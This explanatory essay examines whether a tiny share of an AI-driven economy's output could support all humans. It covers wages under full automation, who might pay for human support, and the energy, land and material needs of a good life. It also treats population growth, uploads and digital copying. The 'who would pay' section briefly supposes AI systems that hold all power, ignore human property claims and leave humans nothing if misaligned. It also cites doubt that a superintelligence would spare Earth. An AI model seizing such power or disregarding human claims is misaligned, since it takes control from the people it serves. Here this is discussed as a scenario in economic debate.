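# Would a tiny share of an AI economy's output be enough for humanity to flourish?

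## What is the claim, and who makes it?

According to the small-share argument, an economy in which AI systems and robots do nearly all productive work could grow so large that giving every human a good life would be easy, because it would take only a tiny fraction of the economy's resources. Economists, bloggers and technology executives have made versions of this argument, mostly in response to the fear that AI will leave people unable to earn a living.

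An AI economy here means one in which AI systems and robots do nearly all productive work, including building more AI systems and robots. Today the supply of people limits growth, because a company that wants a second factory has to find people to build and staff it. An economy that builds its own workforce keeps growing until it runs short of something else, such as energy or land. The human share is the fraction of total output, or of one such resource, that goes to humans. The opportunity cost of a resource is what it would have yielded in its best other use. If a data center on the site of a park would earn a million dollars a year, that is the park's opportunity cost, even though the park itself may cost almost nothing to look after.

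### Why wages might stop supporting people

*Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, uses "full automation" to mean an economy where machines can make every good, or a close substitute for it, and where capital is abundant. Capital here means everything productive besides labor, such as tools, buildings, and data centers. The economic argument doesn't require that nobody has a job. People may still work in such an economy, but production no longer requires their labor.

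At present capital needs workers, which is why two centuries of machinery have raised wages. A hammer is worth little without someone to swing it, so adding hammers makes each worker more valuable. Trammell and Patel compare the owners of capital to people who own the oases in a desert. While water is scarce, they do well. If they all dig new wells, the price of water falls faster than the quantity rises, so their combined income falls and everyone who drinks benefits. On the standard view capital has behaved like the water, and its share of income in rich countries has stayed between about 20 and 40 percent. A robot that can replace workers breaks this pattern. Each new robot is useful without a worker to operate it, so robots stay useful as they multiply, and the share of income that goes to their owners climbs toward 100 percent.

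Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, gives this a formal treatment. In his model, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means that enough computing power, or compute, can do any economically valuable work. In the simplest case, where growth depends on every kind of work, output ends up as

Y = A × (Q + H)

where Q is the economy's total compute, H is the compute it would take to replicate the skills of all human workers, and A is the output that one unit of compute yields. A worker earns A times the compute needed to replace that worker. Nothing in that wage grows with Q. Labor's share of income is H / (Q + H), which shrinks toward zero as compute piles up. Restrepo cites estimates of up to 10^18 operations per second for a human brain and 10^54 for the compute a civilization might eventually run. Ten billion brains at the top estimate would come to 10^28, so labor's share would be about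 one part in 10^26.

Wages need not fall even if their share of output shrinks toward zero, though economists disagree about this. Restrepo proves that total wages never drop below their level before AGI if compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. Workers could in principle withdraw to a zone without AI and produce what they did before, so a competitive market must pay them at least as much in total as they would make there. If they also had to outbid the AI economy for land and energy, wages alone would no longer be guaranteed to stay above that level. Restrepo thinks the damage would be limited, since AGI would also expand the supply of energy and usable land, and he adds that wages and the returns to land, taken together, would still rise. Workers who own no land could still lose.

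Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect worse, predicting in *Life after work* that wages will collapse, possibly below what it takes to keep a person alive. A common reply appeals to comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is worse at everything gains by specializing in whatever they are least bad at and trading for the rest. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, doubts that this protects anyone. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he argues that if AI systems are thousands of times more productive than people, tiny transaction costs could make trade with humans not worthwhile. A participant in the online discussion of *agi will not make labor worthless* objected more simply that comparative advantage guarantees work, but not work that pays enough to eat.

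Some paid work could survive all this. The paper *what will remain for people to do* lists three reasons: comparative advantage, buyers' preference for getting some goods from a human, and people's wish to have a human exercise moral judgment in some decisions. The small-share argument is meant to hold even if there are few such jobs and wages are too low to live on, because people can have other kinds of income. Retired people live on savings, rent and pensions, and the economist Robin Hanson has pictured all of humanity in their position. Anyone with neither work nor property would depend on government transfers or charity.

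### The argument, step by step

Few of its proponents write the argument out in full. Set down in order, it runs:

1. What a human needs for a good life is bounded.
2. The AI economy becomes vast.
3. So the human share can be tiny.
4. So supporting humans is cheap.
5. So somebody will do it.
6. And the result is good.

The first four steps concern quantities. If N people each need resources worth c, and the economy produces Y, the human share is N × c / Y. If N and c stay fixed, every doubling of the economy halves the share, and ten doublings cut it to about a thousandth of what it was. This depends on people's demands being bounded, because if they grew as fast as the economy, the share would never fall. The move from the third step to the fourth is also open to doubt, because a tiny fraction of something enormous can still be a great deal to whoever has to give it up.

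The fifth step is about motives and institutions. If humanity needs only a tiny share of output, there is one less reason to refuse it that share, but that doesn't give anyone a reason to provide it. The sixth step is about values. Someone could accept the first five steps and still think that a well-fed humanity with no say over its future had suffered a terrible loss.

### Who would pay

People who make the argument often leave the payer vague, and the fifth step looks quite different depending on who it is.

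In one version, humans keep legal ownership of the machines and live on the returns, with gifts from the rich for those who own nothing. Rudolf Laine, who writes on the economics of AI, has worked through a very stingy form of this, in which American billionaires give 1% of their wealth to the rest of the world. Laine calculates that their wealth would have to double 16 times from today before that 1% came to $500,000 for every person on Earth. For eight billion people, $500,000 each comes to $4 quadrillion, so the billionaires would have to hold $400 quadrillion. Sixteen doublings multiply a fortune by 65,536, which implies that their wealth today is about $6 trillion.

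A different starting figure changes the number of doublings only slightly. Fortune (2026) reports an Oxfam estimate of $18.3 trillion for the combined wealth of billionaires worldwide, and from that figure the same gift needs between 14 and 15 doublings. The time needed depends heavily on the growth rate. Amodei thinks sustained growth of 10 to 20% a year may be possible. At those rates, 16 doublings take between 60 and 116 years, which is too late for most people alive now. Laine has in mind an economy that doubles in months, and if it doubles every six months, the wait is eight years. The fortunes also have to grow in what they can buy for human needs, which is a stricter test than growth in dollars. Laine offers the figure to set material comfort aside. He worries mainly that states and companies will lose their reasons to care about people whose work they don't need.

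The best-known statement of the charitable version is half-joking. At the start of 2026, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander published *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* on Astral Codex Ten. It was written for well-off people in Silicon Valley who feared ending up in a "permanent underclass" unless they got rich before AI took over. Alexander told them that even if a few oligarchs captured everything, Amodei had pledged to give away 10% of his wealth, so "your worst-case scenario is owning a terraformed moon in one of his galaxies".

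Alexander made the point more soberly in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 415*. If the economy grows a hundredfold, $25,000 in the stock market becomes $2.5 million. Someone with no savings could stay as well off as today if 1% of wealth were redistributed, or 0.0001% if the economy grew a millionfold. He says that about 2% of income in the United States now goes through charity and 25% through government. He concedes that workers in the first industries to be automated may have a very bad time before these gains arrive, and that rule by a few oligarchs would be a serious loss whatever its effect on living standards. His $2.5 million figure depends on small investors getting the same returns as everyone else. Trammell and Patel give reasons to doubt that they will, since the fastest-growing AI firms tend to be private, and privately held firms' share of American corporate capital has risen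 from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

A second version relies on governments. Its fullest statement is *Life after work*, which Barnett and colleagues published through their company Mechanize, whose declared goal is to bring about full automation as soon as possible. They compare the future they expect to Qatar, where migrants make up about 94% of the workforce and citizens receive minimum pensions worth over $5,700 a month and can retire at 50. Humans would be like the citizens, and trillions of digital workers and robots would be like the migrants. They treat a tenfold rise in GDP as a very conservative guess, and calculate that if US tax revenue rose in proportion, the country could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult more than $150,000 a year. As evidence that it might choose to, they point out that social spending in developed countries has climbed from single digits to between 15%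 and 35% of GDP over a century, and that the rich are heavily taxed despite their obvious interest in abolishing those taxes.

This is a real argument for the fifth step, and the evidence of rising social spending is hard to dismiss. But that spending grew in countries that needed their citizens as workers and soldiers, and the trend alone doesn't show whether it would continue if they were no longer needed. Qatar's citizens do well because the state is theirs and migrants have no power over it, so the comparison assumes that trillions of machines would stay in the migrants' position. The $150,000 figure also depends on tax changes, because governments now raise much of their revenue by taxing wages, which the authors expect to collapse soon. Revenue would keep pace with GDP only if taxes moved onto capital. The authors also admit that people who own next to nothing might "live dreary lives,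 and perhaps even starve", though they think the risk is small for citizens of rich democracies, who are a minority of the world's population.

Executives in the industry have made similar proposals. Fortune reports that Elon Musk talks of a "universal high income". Amodei writes that he and his co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, but he thinks a problem this size will in the end require government, and he calls progressive taxation the natural response to "an enormous economic pie" that few people share. Such taxes are politically contested. Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026) reports that in California, Tom Steyer, a billionaire running for governor, supported a proposed tax on billionaires, while the sitting governor, Gavin Newsom, opposed it.

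The third version drops human owners and human governments. AI systems already hold all the power, and nobody can enforce a deed or a tax against them, but they spare humans because doing so takes almost none of their resources. Earth catches less than a billionth of the Sun's light. This version depends almost entirely on how little the AI systems would give up, since no court or electorate could compel them. The essay *on owning galaxies* is aimed at people who hold the first version and expect human property rights to survive the arrival of a superintelligence. It argues that property rights rest on somebody's power to enforce them, and that an AI far stronger than any state would have no more reason to honor a share certificate than the Spanish had to honor Aztec claims to gold. Alexander, replying in the comments, gave up the third version, writing that if the AI is misaligned, meaning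 that it pursues goals its makers did not intend, "obviously nobody gets anything". He defended only the case where AI systems follow the rules their developers wrote for them and money keeps its value because the existing order continues.

### A larger income and a vanishing share

Trammell and Patel start from much the same picture of the future as the optimists but are alarmed by it. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and the poorer half of American households hold 1% of publicly traded stocks. Once nearly all income comes from capital, they argue, income will be at least as unequal as wealth is now. Inequality will then grow, because the rich tend to save more of their income and get better returns on their savings, and there will no longer be any wages to offset this. Without strong redistribution, nearly everything will end up with whoever was richest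 at the start and saved the most, or with their heirs.

None of this requires anyone to get poorer. Suppose, using made-up rates, that a family's savings grow by 10% a year while the largest fortunes and the economy grow by 20%. After fifty years the family is about 117 times richer, but the economy is about 9,100 times bigger, so the family's share of it has fallen to roughly a seventy-eighth of what it was. Trammell and Patel distinguish a person's place in the distribution from their absolute budget. Their warnings are about place in the distribution, while the small-share argument is about absolute budgets. In their essay, the share that vanishes belongs to everyone except the richest. The richest are still human, so by the strict definition the human share could stay high while most people's part of it fell to nearly nothing.

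Their remedy is a steep, progressive tax on capital. They think automation would make this easier in one way, as long as democracy lasts, because the state would no longer have to let people keep large earnings to encourage hard work. But it would also make the tax harder to sustain, because capital can leave. Suppose one of two countries raises its tax and investors put all their new money in the other. At a 5% return, the low-tax country takes around a decade to hold twice as much capital. At 100%, which a fast-growing AI economy might offer, it takes a year.

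How much the lost share matters to the family in the example depends on what it wants to buy. With a budget that has grown 117-fold, the family can buy more medicine, clothes and entertainment, because machines can make more of them. But machines can't make more land on Earth, so the family must bid for a plot against fortunes that have grown 9,100-fold.

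## How much energy, land and matter does a good human life need?

The small-share argument starts from the claim that a person needs only a limited amount to live a good life. Prices in an AI economy could be completely different from today's, so physical quantities are a safer way to check this claim than money. The three that matter most are energy, land and tonnes of material.

### The body and its food

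A human body uses about 100 watts on average, or about 2,060 kilocalories a day, which is an ordinary diet. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky multiplies 100 watts by eight billion people and gets 800 gigawatts. That is about one part in 210,000 of the roughly 170,000 terawatts of sunlight Earth receives. Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence that wanted to keep humanity alive could easily do so, but he doubts that it would want to.

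Plants are inefficient at turning sunlight into food, though. Chlorophyll can use only about half of the energy in sunlight, because the rest arrives at the wrong wavelengths. The plant loses much of that half as heat while it makes sugar, burns some of the sugar to stay alive, and puts a good part of what remains into roots and stalks. The field may also be bare for several months of the year. The world's wheat fields yield around 3.5 tonnes of grain per hectare a year, an average of 0.15 watts of food energy per square meter. Sunlight at ground level averages about 185 watts per square meter, so wheat turns less than a thousandth of it into food. At that yield, one person's 100 watts takes about 650 square meters of wheat, which receives 120 kilowatts of sunlight. Meat usually needs far more land than grain does, because animals burn most of what they eat.

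### Energy for a decent life

People also need houses, clean water, clothes, hospitals and ways of getting around. Researchers estimate the energy for these by listing goods and services, working out how much energy it takes to make and run each one, and adding up the results. *Providing decent living with minimum energy* (Millward-Hopkins, Steinberger and colleagues, 2020) applies this method to the whole world population in 2050 and gets 15.3 gigajoules (GJ) per person per year, with national figures between 13 and 18.4 GJ. One GJ a year is 32 watts running nonstop, so 15.3 GJ a year is about 480 watts, nearly five times the power a human body uses.

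The list gives each person 15 square meters of floor space in a household of four, 50 liters of water a day and, each year, 4 kilograms of new clothes and 5,000 to 15,000 kilometers of travel, with more travel in thinly populated countries. Each household has a cooker, a fridge-freezer and a laptop, and everyone over ten has a phone. The list also includes schools, hospitals, roads and data networks. Producing food and moving people take about 3 GJ each, while housing, healthcare and hygiene take about 1.5 GJ each. The total excludes the energy in the food itself, which would add another 3 GJ.

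The result is low partly because Millward-Hopkins and colleagues count final energy, the energy that reaches the user, which excludes what power stations waste. They also assume that the world replaces all its buildings with very efficient new ones and relies heavily on public transport. When they allow smaller households, more floor space, more meat and more flying, the figure rises to 24 GJ. Less advanced technology alone raises it to 26 GJ, and both changes together raise it to about 40 GJ.

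*Closing decent living gaps in energy and emissions scenarios* (Kikstra, Daioglou and colleagues, 2025) estimates the energy needed to meet a similar standard with the infrastructure that countries had in 2020. The global average is 22.3 GJ, more than half of it for transport, and the need in most countries is between 17 and 35 GJ. In the paper's sustainable development scenarios, better efficiency lowers that range to between 9 and 23 GJ by 2040. The IPCC, the United Nations' panel of climate scientists, gives 20 to 50 GJ. *Future Energy and Material Scenarios Based on Decent Living Standards* (Vélez-Henao, Streeck and colleagues, 2026), which reviews 96 studies of this kind, finds that estimates vary most for transport.

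In *The labour and resource use requirements of a good life for all* (2025), McElroy and O'Neill took the same kind of basic list and traced the spending through the supply chains that serve the United Kingdom today. They got 35 GJ per person, and concluded that a life on this basket "fails to provide essential needs". In *Degrowth is more than just consuming less* (2025), written for the ecological economics group L4E, McElroy explains that households would have no beds, furniture, eating utensils or computers, and that there would be no money for universities, public safety, government or the upkeep of buildings and machines. Some of these gaps come from the method, because McElroy and O'Neill set spending at zero wherever the original list didn't mention something. The criticism is still fair, because a good life requires a society with police and courts.

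McElroy and O'Neill then estimated the energy needed for a better basket. It comes from the Joseph Rowntree Foundation, a British charity that asks groups of UK residents what nobody in the country should have to live without. It includes larger apartments, furniture, laptops, some meals out, university education and a working government. Providing it takes 73 GJ per person a year, or 2.3 kilowatts, which McElroy puts at 28% above what the average person in the world uses now.

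The better basket would also take 46 hours of paid work a week from each worker at today's productivity. In an AI economy machines would do that work, using power that the 73 GJ doesn't include. The addition is probably small. If each robot replaced one worker, worked the same hours and drew 1 kilowatt, including its computing, the robots would add about 130 watts for each member of the population, or around 6% of the 2.3 kilowatts. The addition would be larger if the robots' computers used much more power.

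### Where more energy stops helping

Another way to set a standard is to find the point at which more energy stops making people better off. Rob Jackson of Stanford and his colleagues did this in *Human well-being and per capita energy use* (2022), using data for 140 countries from 1971 to 2018 and nine measures related to well-being, including life expectancy, infant mortality, happiness and food supply. According to Stanford University's summary, *Stanford study finds high energy use provides little benefit for health* (2022), most of the measures improved steeply with energy use and then peaked at averages between 10 and 75 GJ per person a year. Air quality kept improving up to 125 GJ. In 2018 the world average was 79 GJ and the American average was 284 GJ, or about 9 kilowatts. These figures are for primary energy, which includes what power stations and refineries lose, so they are higher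 than the estimates of final energy.

The plateau could understate or overstate how much energy a good life needs. It could understate the need because some of the measures have a ceiling. Once everybody has electricity and clean water, a country can't score any higher on access to them, however much better its citizens' lives become. Even happiness surveys usually use a scale that stops at ten. A person may prefer life with a larger house and more holidays abroad even if none of the nine measures changes. The plateau could overstate the need because, as Millward-Hopkins and colleagues point out, comparisons between countries include the waste and inequality in how those countries now use energy. A better-organized society might reach the same plateau with less.

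Plausible figures for the power a person needs range from a bare minimum of about half a kilowatt to the 9 kilowatts an American uses. These figures are within a factor of twenty of each other, which is close enough for the small-share argument. Someone who doubts that the minimum is generous enough can test the argument with the American figure.

### Land

Land is a harder constraint than energy. *Water, land, materials, and emissions for providing decent living standards* (Vélez-Henao, Streeck and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much land a decent life would require in 176 countries, counting farmland and other land that supplies the goods people use. With the diets and technology of 2015, a person would need from 1,430 square meters in the Democratic Republic of the Congo to 7,970 in Iceland, mainly because of differences in food. With clean electricity, half as much meat, and cycling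 in place of some car journeys, the world's 2015 population would have needed 20 million square kilometers, about 2,700 square meters each.

Ten billion people at 2,700 square meters each would occupy 27 million square kilometers, or 18% of Earth's land. If everyone needed as much as a person in Iceland, the total would be 80 million square kilometers, more than half of Earth's land, counting deserts and ice sheets. So if an AI economy stayed on Earth, the human share of land would not be tiny, at least while people ate food from farms.

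Technology has already reduced the land needed to feed a person. Millward-Hopkins and colleagues note that foraging could support less than 1% of today's population. Growing food without fields could reduce the land needed further, but it would take more energy. If the lamps and plants in an indoor farm together turned 2% of their electricity into edible calories, one person's food would take 5 kilowatts, about ten times the whole decent-living energy budget. Bacteria that feed on hydrogen could be much more efficient, and companies have begun to make small amounts of protein from them. If such a process turned a fifth of its electricity into food, a person would need 500 watts, which about 14 square meters of ordinary solar panels could supply. Both efficiencies are assumptions, and people might not want to live on bacterial protein. But if energy became cheap enough, the land for one person's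 food could fall from thousands of square meters to a few dozen.

Housing needs much less land. The 15 square meters of floor space per person in the decent-living studies would come to 150,000 square kilometers for ten billion people, even if every building had one story. A far more generous plot of 1,000 square meters for every household of four would take 2.5 million square kilometers, under 2% of Earth's land.

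Technology can't shrink the land needed for wild nature, because people who value forests want them to stay where they are. In 2022 nearly 200 governments agreed on a target of conserving 30% of the planet's land and sea by 2030. The land share is about 45 million square kilometers, more than the farmland needed for ten billion decent lives. Many people would count a world without wild places as a loss, even if they never visited any. Whether to count wild places as a human need is a value judgment, and it changes the land estimate more than any assumption about housing does.

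### Materials

Vélez-Henao and colleagues estimate that a decent life takes 3 to 16 tonnes of materials per person per year with 2015 technology, depending on the country, and 2 to 5 tonnes in their efficient scenario. McElroy and O'Neill's better basket takes 13.2 tonnes, and the United States now uses about 30 tonnes per person. If ten billion people used 30 tonnes each, the total would be 300 billion tonnes a year, more than three times what the world extracted in 2015.

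Much of this flow results from how people make things now. With 2015 technology, electricity accounts for 34% of the materials needed for a decent life, largely because power stations burn coal and other fuels. Clean electricity would remove most of that. Steel, glass and copper remain after use, so an economy with plenty of cheap energy could recycle nearly all of them. A person would then mainly need a stock of buildings, vehicles and machines, plus a small flow of new material to replace losses.

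Vélez-Henao and colleagues estimate that a decent life requires a stock of 26 to 29 tonnes of materials per person. For ten billion people that is about 280 billion tonnes, or three years of global extraction at the 2015 rate. As rock, it would form a cube just under 5 kilometers on a side. The estimate is somewhat low because it includes school and hospital buildings but not medical instruments, desks or internet servers. Even if an American life needed nine times as much, in line with the annual figures, the cube for ten billion such lives would be about 10 kilometers on a side.

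Cheap energy would also help with water. The efficient scenario needs 98 to 328 cubic meters of water per person per year. The highest estimate by Millward-Hopkins and colleagues of the energy needed to supply water is 17 megajoules per cubic meter. At that rate, even 328 cubic meters a year would take only about 180 watts per person.

### Ten billion people against the sunlight

The table below shows the energy needed for ten billion people at three living standards. It compares each total with the sunlight reaching Earth (1.7 × 10^17 watts) and the Sun's whole output (about 3.8 × 10^26 watts).

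| Living standard | Energy per person | Total for ten billion | Share of sunlight reaching Earth | Share of the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decent living (Millward-Hopkins and colleagues) | 15.3 GJ a year, or 0.48 kW | 4.8 TW | 0.003% | 1.3 × 10^-14 |
| Acceptable minimum in the UK (McElroy and O'Neill) | 73 GJ a year, or 2.3 kW | 23 TW | 0.014% | 6 × 10^-14 |
| Average American use in 2018 (Stanford University) | 284 GJ a year, or 9 kW | 90 TW | 0.05% | 2.4 × 10^-13 |

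The totals count the energy used, and solar panels must collect more than that in sunlight. Panels that convert a fifth of the light they receive would need 450 terawatts of sunlight, about 0.26% of what reaches Earth, to deliver 90 terawatts. They would cover 2.4 million square kilometers, roughly the area of Algeria, and gaps between the rows would add to that.

Farming raises the number far more. The 27 million square kilometers that supply ten billion decent lives receive about 5,000 terawatts of sunlight, which is 3% of the Earth's total and a thousand times the energy in the table's top row. If people also want to keep the Earth roughly as it is, with daylight, seasons and wild places, they need nearly all the sunlight that reaches it. That is about 4.5 × 10^-10 of the Sun's output, or about 1,900 times as much energy as ten billion Americans use.

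These totals also assume that everyone gets an equal amount. Vélez-Henao and colleagues examine South Africa, one of the most unequal countries in the world. They find that if energy use there stayed as unequal as it is now, bringing the poorest tenth up to a decent standard would require a total energy footprint seven times the decent-living level. Seven times the global decent-living total is 34 terawatts, or 0.02% of Earth's sunlight, so the share would still be small with that much inequality.

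A count of watts leaves out some needs, such as care, which is mostly other people's time and attention. In McElroy and O'Neill's 2024 draft, the basic basket includes no paid care for children or the elderly, and the better one includes about half of what the UK spends on it. Machines could do this work, but some people will want a human nurse, and the number of humans doesn't rise with the size of the economy.

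The better basket also leaves out defense, though it includes public administration. How much defense people need depends on who might attack them and how strong the attacker is, so no fixed number of kilowatts could cover it.

High status can't be supplied to everyone, because a person has it only if others have less. Some goods, such as land, also exist in a fixed amount. Dividing all the land on Earth equally among ten billion people would give each of them 1.5 hectares, but much of that would be in Antarctica or the Sahara. Cheap energy could cool the desert and bring water to it, but land on the Mediterranean coast would still be scarce.

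## Would human demands stay small?

Ten billion people living as Americans do now would use about 90 terawatts, equal to about 0.05% of the sunlight that reaches Earth. That total could grow if there are more people or if each person wants more. Over centuries, the rate of growth matters far more than the starting level.

### How many people

The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* puts the chance that world population will peak this century at 80%, up from about 30% a decade earlier. According to IISD, a sustainable-development institute, the UN's central projection is about 10.3 billion people in the mid-2080s, then a slow fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. Women had 3.3 children on average in 1990 and now have 2.3. A population needs about 2.1 children per woman to replace itself, because some children die before adulthood and slightly more boys than girls are born.

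Some economists expect an earlier and lower peak. In *Terra Incognita*, Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026) think humanity has probably already fallen below replacement fertility. Their model covers 236 countries and territories since 1950. The country-specific fertility trend is downward in 219 of them and leveling off in none, according to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026). Chip's Polish article on the paper, *Czy ludzkość przestała się rozmnażać?* (2026), gives their peak as about 9 billion people around 2056. The UN's scenario for low birth rates has a similar peak of 8.9 billion in 2053, followed by a fall to 7 billion by 2100, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand* (2026).

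*The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* (Geruso and Spears, 2026) finds that where the number of children women have over their lives has fallen low, it has not rebounded, though it still might. This lifetime number is a better guide than births in a single year, which can fall when women are only postponing children. Government incentives can raise annual births a lot while barely changing the lifetime number. If the average stays below two, the population will keep shrinking, and Spears and Geruso (2023) worry in *With a Whimper* that it could become small enough to be vulnerable to extinction. If these trends continue, population would not push up human demands, and the share of output people need would shrink even if the economy did not grow.

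### Could high-fertility groups take over?

A projection to 2100 covers about three generations. Over ten or twenty generations, a group that is tiny today could make up most of humanity. The Amish, a Christian farming community in North America, number about 400,000 and have been doubling roughly every twenty years. At that pace they would reach 10 billion in about 290 years. This isn't a forecast, since they would run out of farmland long before then, but it shows that a world average is a poor guide to population in the distant future.

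*The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely* (Collins and Page, 2018) adds this effect to the UN's method for projecting population. Children from large families make up a bigger share of their generation than their parents did of theirs, and they partly share their parents' tendency to have many children. In one group of Danes, the 8.8% who had four or more siblings produced 15.1% of the births. Twin and family studies attribute 20 to 40% of the variation in family size to genes, at least in countries where birth rates have already fallen. Assuming 30%, Collins and Page projected world fertility of 2.21 births per woman at the end of the century, compared with 1.82 without the genetic effect. Their projected population in 2100 was 12.4 billion and still growing, compared with 11.3 billion without the effect.

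So far, birth rates have fallen rather than risen. Wood Mackenzie puts world fertility in 2025 at 2.2 children per woman, the level Collins and Page projected for the 2090s. But they warned that cultural change could speed up or delay the rise they expected. A few decades of falling birth rates also don't refute an effect that builds over generations.

The theoretical objection comes from Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*. Suppose that a woman in a high-fertility group has F daughters on average, and that a fraction p of them keep the group's habits. If nobody joins from outside, the group grows only if

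p × F > 1

A group with large families can therefore shrink if enough of its children leave. In one example, high-fertility women have 1.2 daughters on average and low-fertility women have 0.33. Four in five daughters of the first group stay in it and a quarter of the daughters of the second group join it, but the population still declines.

The example's figures imply that the population shrinks by only about 1.3% per generation, though. If 85% of the daughters stayed instead of 80%, it would grow by nearly 4% per generation. The example proves that takeover isn't guaranteed, but a small increase in the share of daughters who stay reverses the result. The Amish are far above the borderline. They have about six children per woman, roughly 85% of whom remain Amish, so p × F is about 2.5.

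Arenberg and colleagues also have evidence that high-fertility groups don't stay that way. In surveys of 48 mostly developing countries, fertility fell in all but two. In India, it fell in all 16 groups of women they defined by region, religion, education and whether the women lived in a city. Among American women born between the 1940s and the 1970s, fertility fell by about 20% for both the religious and the nonreligious. The proportion of Americans who call themselves religious also dropped, from 57% in 1988 to 43% in 2019.

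The blog post *Perpetually Declining Population?* replies that groups of this size are too big to show the individual differences that matter. Before reliable contraception, people who wanted sex had children whether or not they wanted them, so there was little natural selection for the desire for children itself. Now there is, and the people with the strongest desire are scattered through every group, so group averages don't reveal them. Galiani and Sosa also expect growth to return, but through culture. Their abstract, in Marginal Revolution's *The fertility asymptote?* (2026), describes a model in which groups that have many children and retain them as members, especially religious communities, become a larger share of the population until the total rises again.

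The evidence favors a population peak and decline over the next century, but it is less clear about the next thousand years. A lasting decline requires every group, however small, to keep p × F at or below 1, because a single surviving exception is enough for growth. An AI economy would also change the conditions behind today's birth rates. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick suspect that modern life makes a third child a heavy burden and childlessness easy. If machines did the night feeds and nobody had a career to interrupt, a third child might be little burden, but we can only guess whether parents would want one.

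If medicine ended aging, the population would grow even at low fertility. About 132 million babies are born each year. If every generation were three-quarters the size of the one before and nobody ever died, the population would level off at about 22 billion. If births instead held steady at 132 million, the population would grow by 13 billion a century until deaths from accidents caught up. If one person in 2,000 died each year, about the rate for young adults in rich countries, the population would level off at around 260 billion.

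These figures assume that people who live for centuries have no more children than people who live for eighty years. If women stayed fertile and each kept having two children every century, the population would grow by roughly 0.8% a year, doubling about every ninety years.

### How much each person wants

Well-being seems to keep rising with income, though more and more slowly. In 2010 the economists Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that Americans' day-to-day happiness stopped improving at an income of about $75,000 a year. In 2021 the psychologist Matthew Killingsworth, who used a phone app to ask people how they felt at random moments, found that it kept improving well beyond that. Kahneman and Killingsworth then analyzed the data together and in 2023 agreed that happiness levels off only for the unhappiest fifth or so of people, at around $100,000. For everyone else, each doubling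 of income adds about the same amount of happiness, so going from $50,000 to $100,000 helps about as much as going from $100,000 to $200,000. If that pattern continued indefinitely, more income would always help, but the gain from each extra dollar would soon be tiny.

Spending doesn't level off either. People with more money save more of it, but they also spend more, and what they buy changes. Americans now spend only about a tenth of their disposable income on food, because a rich person can't eat much more than a poor one. Energy use per person in the United States peaked in the 1970s and has since fallen by about a fifth, while output per person has roughly doubled. Some of that fall occurred because Americans now import goods they used to make at home, so the energy used to make them is counted abroad. Still, it is the small-share argument's best evidence that physical needs can stop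 growing while incomes keep rising.

The consumption of the very rich is less reassuring. A large business jet burns about 1,500 liters of fuel an hour, or about 52 gigajoules of energy. Someone who flies one for 300 hours a year uses around 500 kilowatts on flying alone, averaged over the year. That is more than fifty times what an average American uses for everything. If ten billion people did this, they would use 5,000 terawatts, about 3% of the sunlight reaching Earth. If that energy came from fusion plants or from orbit, the waste heat would warm the planet more than a doubling of carbon dioxide would. On Earth, then, even the luxuries that people already buy could not be extended to everyone, although 5,000 terawatts is only about one part in 75 billion of the Sun's output.

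Having one body and 24 hours a day does much to limit a person's physical demands. A jet owner, for example, can be in only one plane at a time.

### People who can run faster or copy themselves

An upload, a person's mind copied from the brain and run on a computer, would have neither limit. Nobody knows how to make one, or whether it would be conscious or count as the same person. If uploads were possible, human demand itself could grow without limit.

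The power an uploaded person would need depends on the hardware. The highest estimate Restrepo cites for the brain is 10^18 operations a second. Today's AI chips manage roughly 10^12 operations a second per watt, so they would need about a megawatt to match it, over a hundred times an average American's energy use. Hardware as efficient as the brain would need only 20 watts, less than a living body uses. With hardware that efficient, moving people onto computers could greatly reduce human demand if they kept living at the ordinary pace.

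People might not want to keep their demands small. An upload running a million times faster than a biological brain would live through a subjective century in under an hour, and if it were as energy-efficient as the brain, it would use 20 megawatts. Ten billion of them would use slightly more than all the sunlight that reaches Earth. People with biological bodies might also want enormous amounts of computing, for example to extend their memories or to live in simulated worlds. If each of ten billion people wanted as much power as the whole Earth gets from the Sun, they would need about four and a half Suns, which is less than a billionth of the light of the Milky Way. A tiny share of a large enough economy could therefore meet even extravagant demands, as long as those demands have a limit.

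Copying is more dangerous because it has no natural stopping point. A child takes about twenty years to grow up, while a copy is an adult as soon as it starts running. An upload that copied itself once a day, and whose copies did the same, would outnumber today's humanity after 33 days if it had enough hardware. Arenberg and colleagues' argument against takeover is also much weaker for copies. Children may reject their parents' way of life, but a copy starts with the same preferences as the original, so p is close to 1. Eventually, nearly all uploads would be descendants of the few who most liked making copies, even if most people who uploaded never made any.

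Any promise of support would have to settle in advance whether each digital copy of a person would count as a human with a claim to it. Digital minds that were never human might have moral claims of their own.

### How long a reserve would last

Suppose that humanity receives reserved resources, meaning energy, land, matter or income set aside for humans and closed to the rest of the economy. If the reserve is R times what humans use at the start, and their use grows by a fraction g each year, it is fully in use after

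T = ln(R) / ln(1 + g)

years. A reserve a thousand times today's need sounds inexhaustible. At 1% growth it lasts 694 years, and at 2% it lasts 349. For comparison, income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for more than a century, and world population grew at about that rate in the 1960s. The growth can come from either source, because demand grows at roughly the sum of the two rates.

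A bigger reserve helps much less than one would expect, because T depends on the logarithm of the reserve's size. The table starts from ten billion people using 9 kilowatts each, as Americans do.

| Reserve | Full after, at 0.1% a year | At 1% a year | At 2% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times the starting need | 6,900 years | 690 years | 350 years |
| All the sunlight reaching Earth | 7,600 years | 760 years | 380 years |
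| All the Sun's light | 29,000 years | 2,900 years | 1,500 years |
| All the Milky Way's light (about 10^37 watts) | 53,000 years | 5,300 years | 2,700 years |

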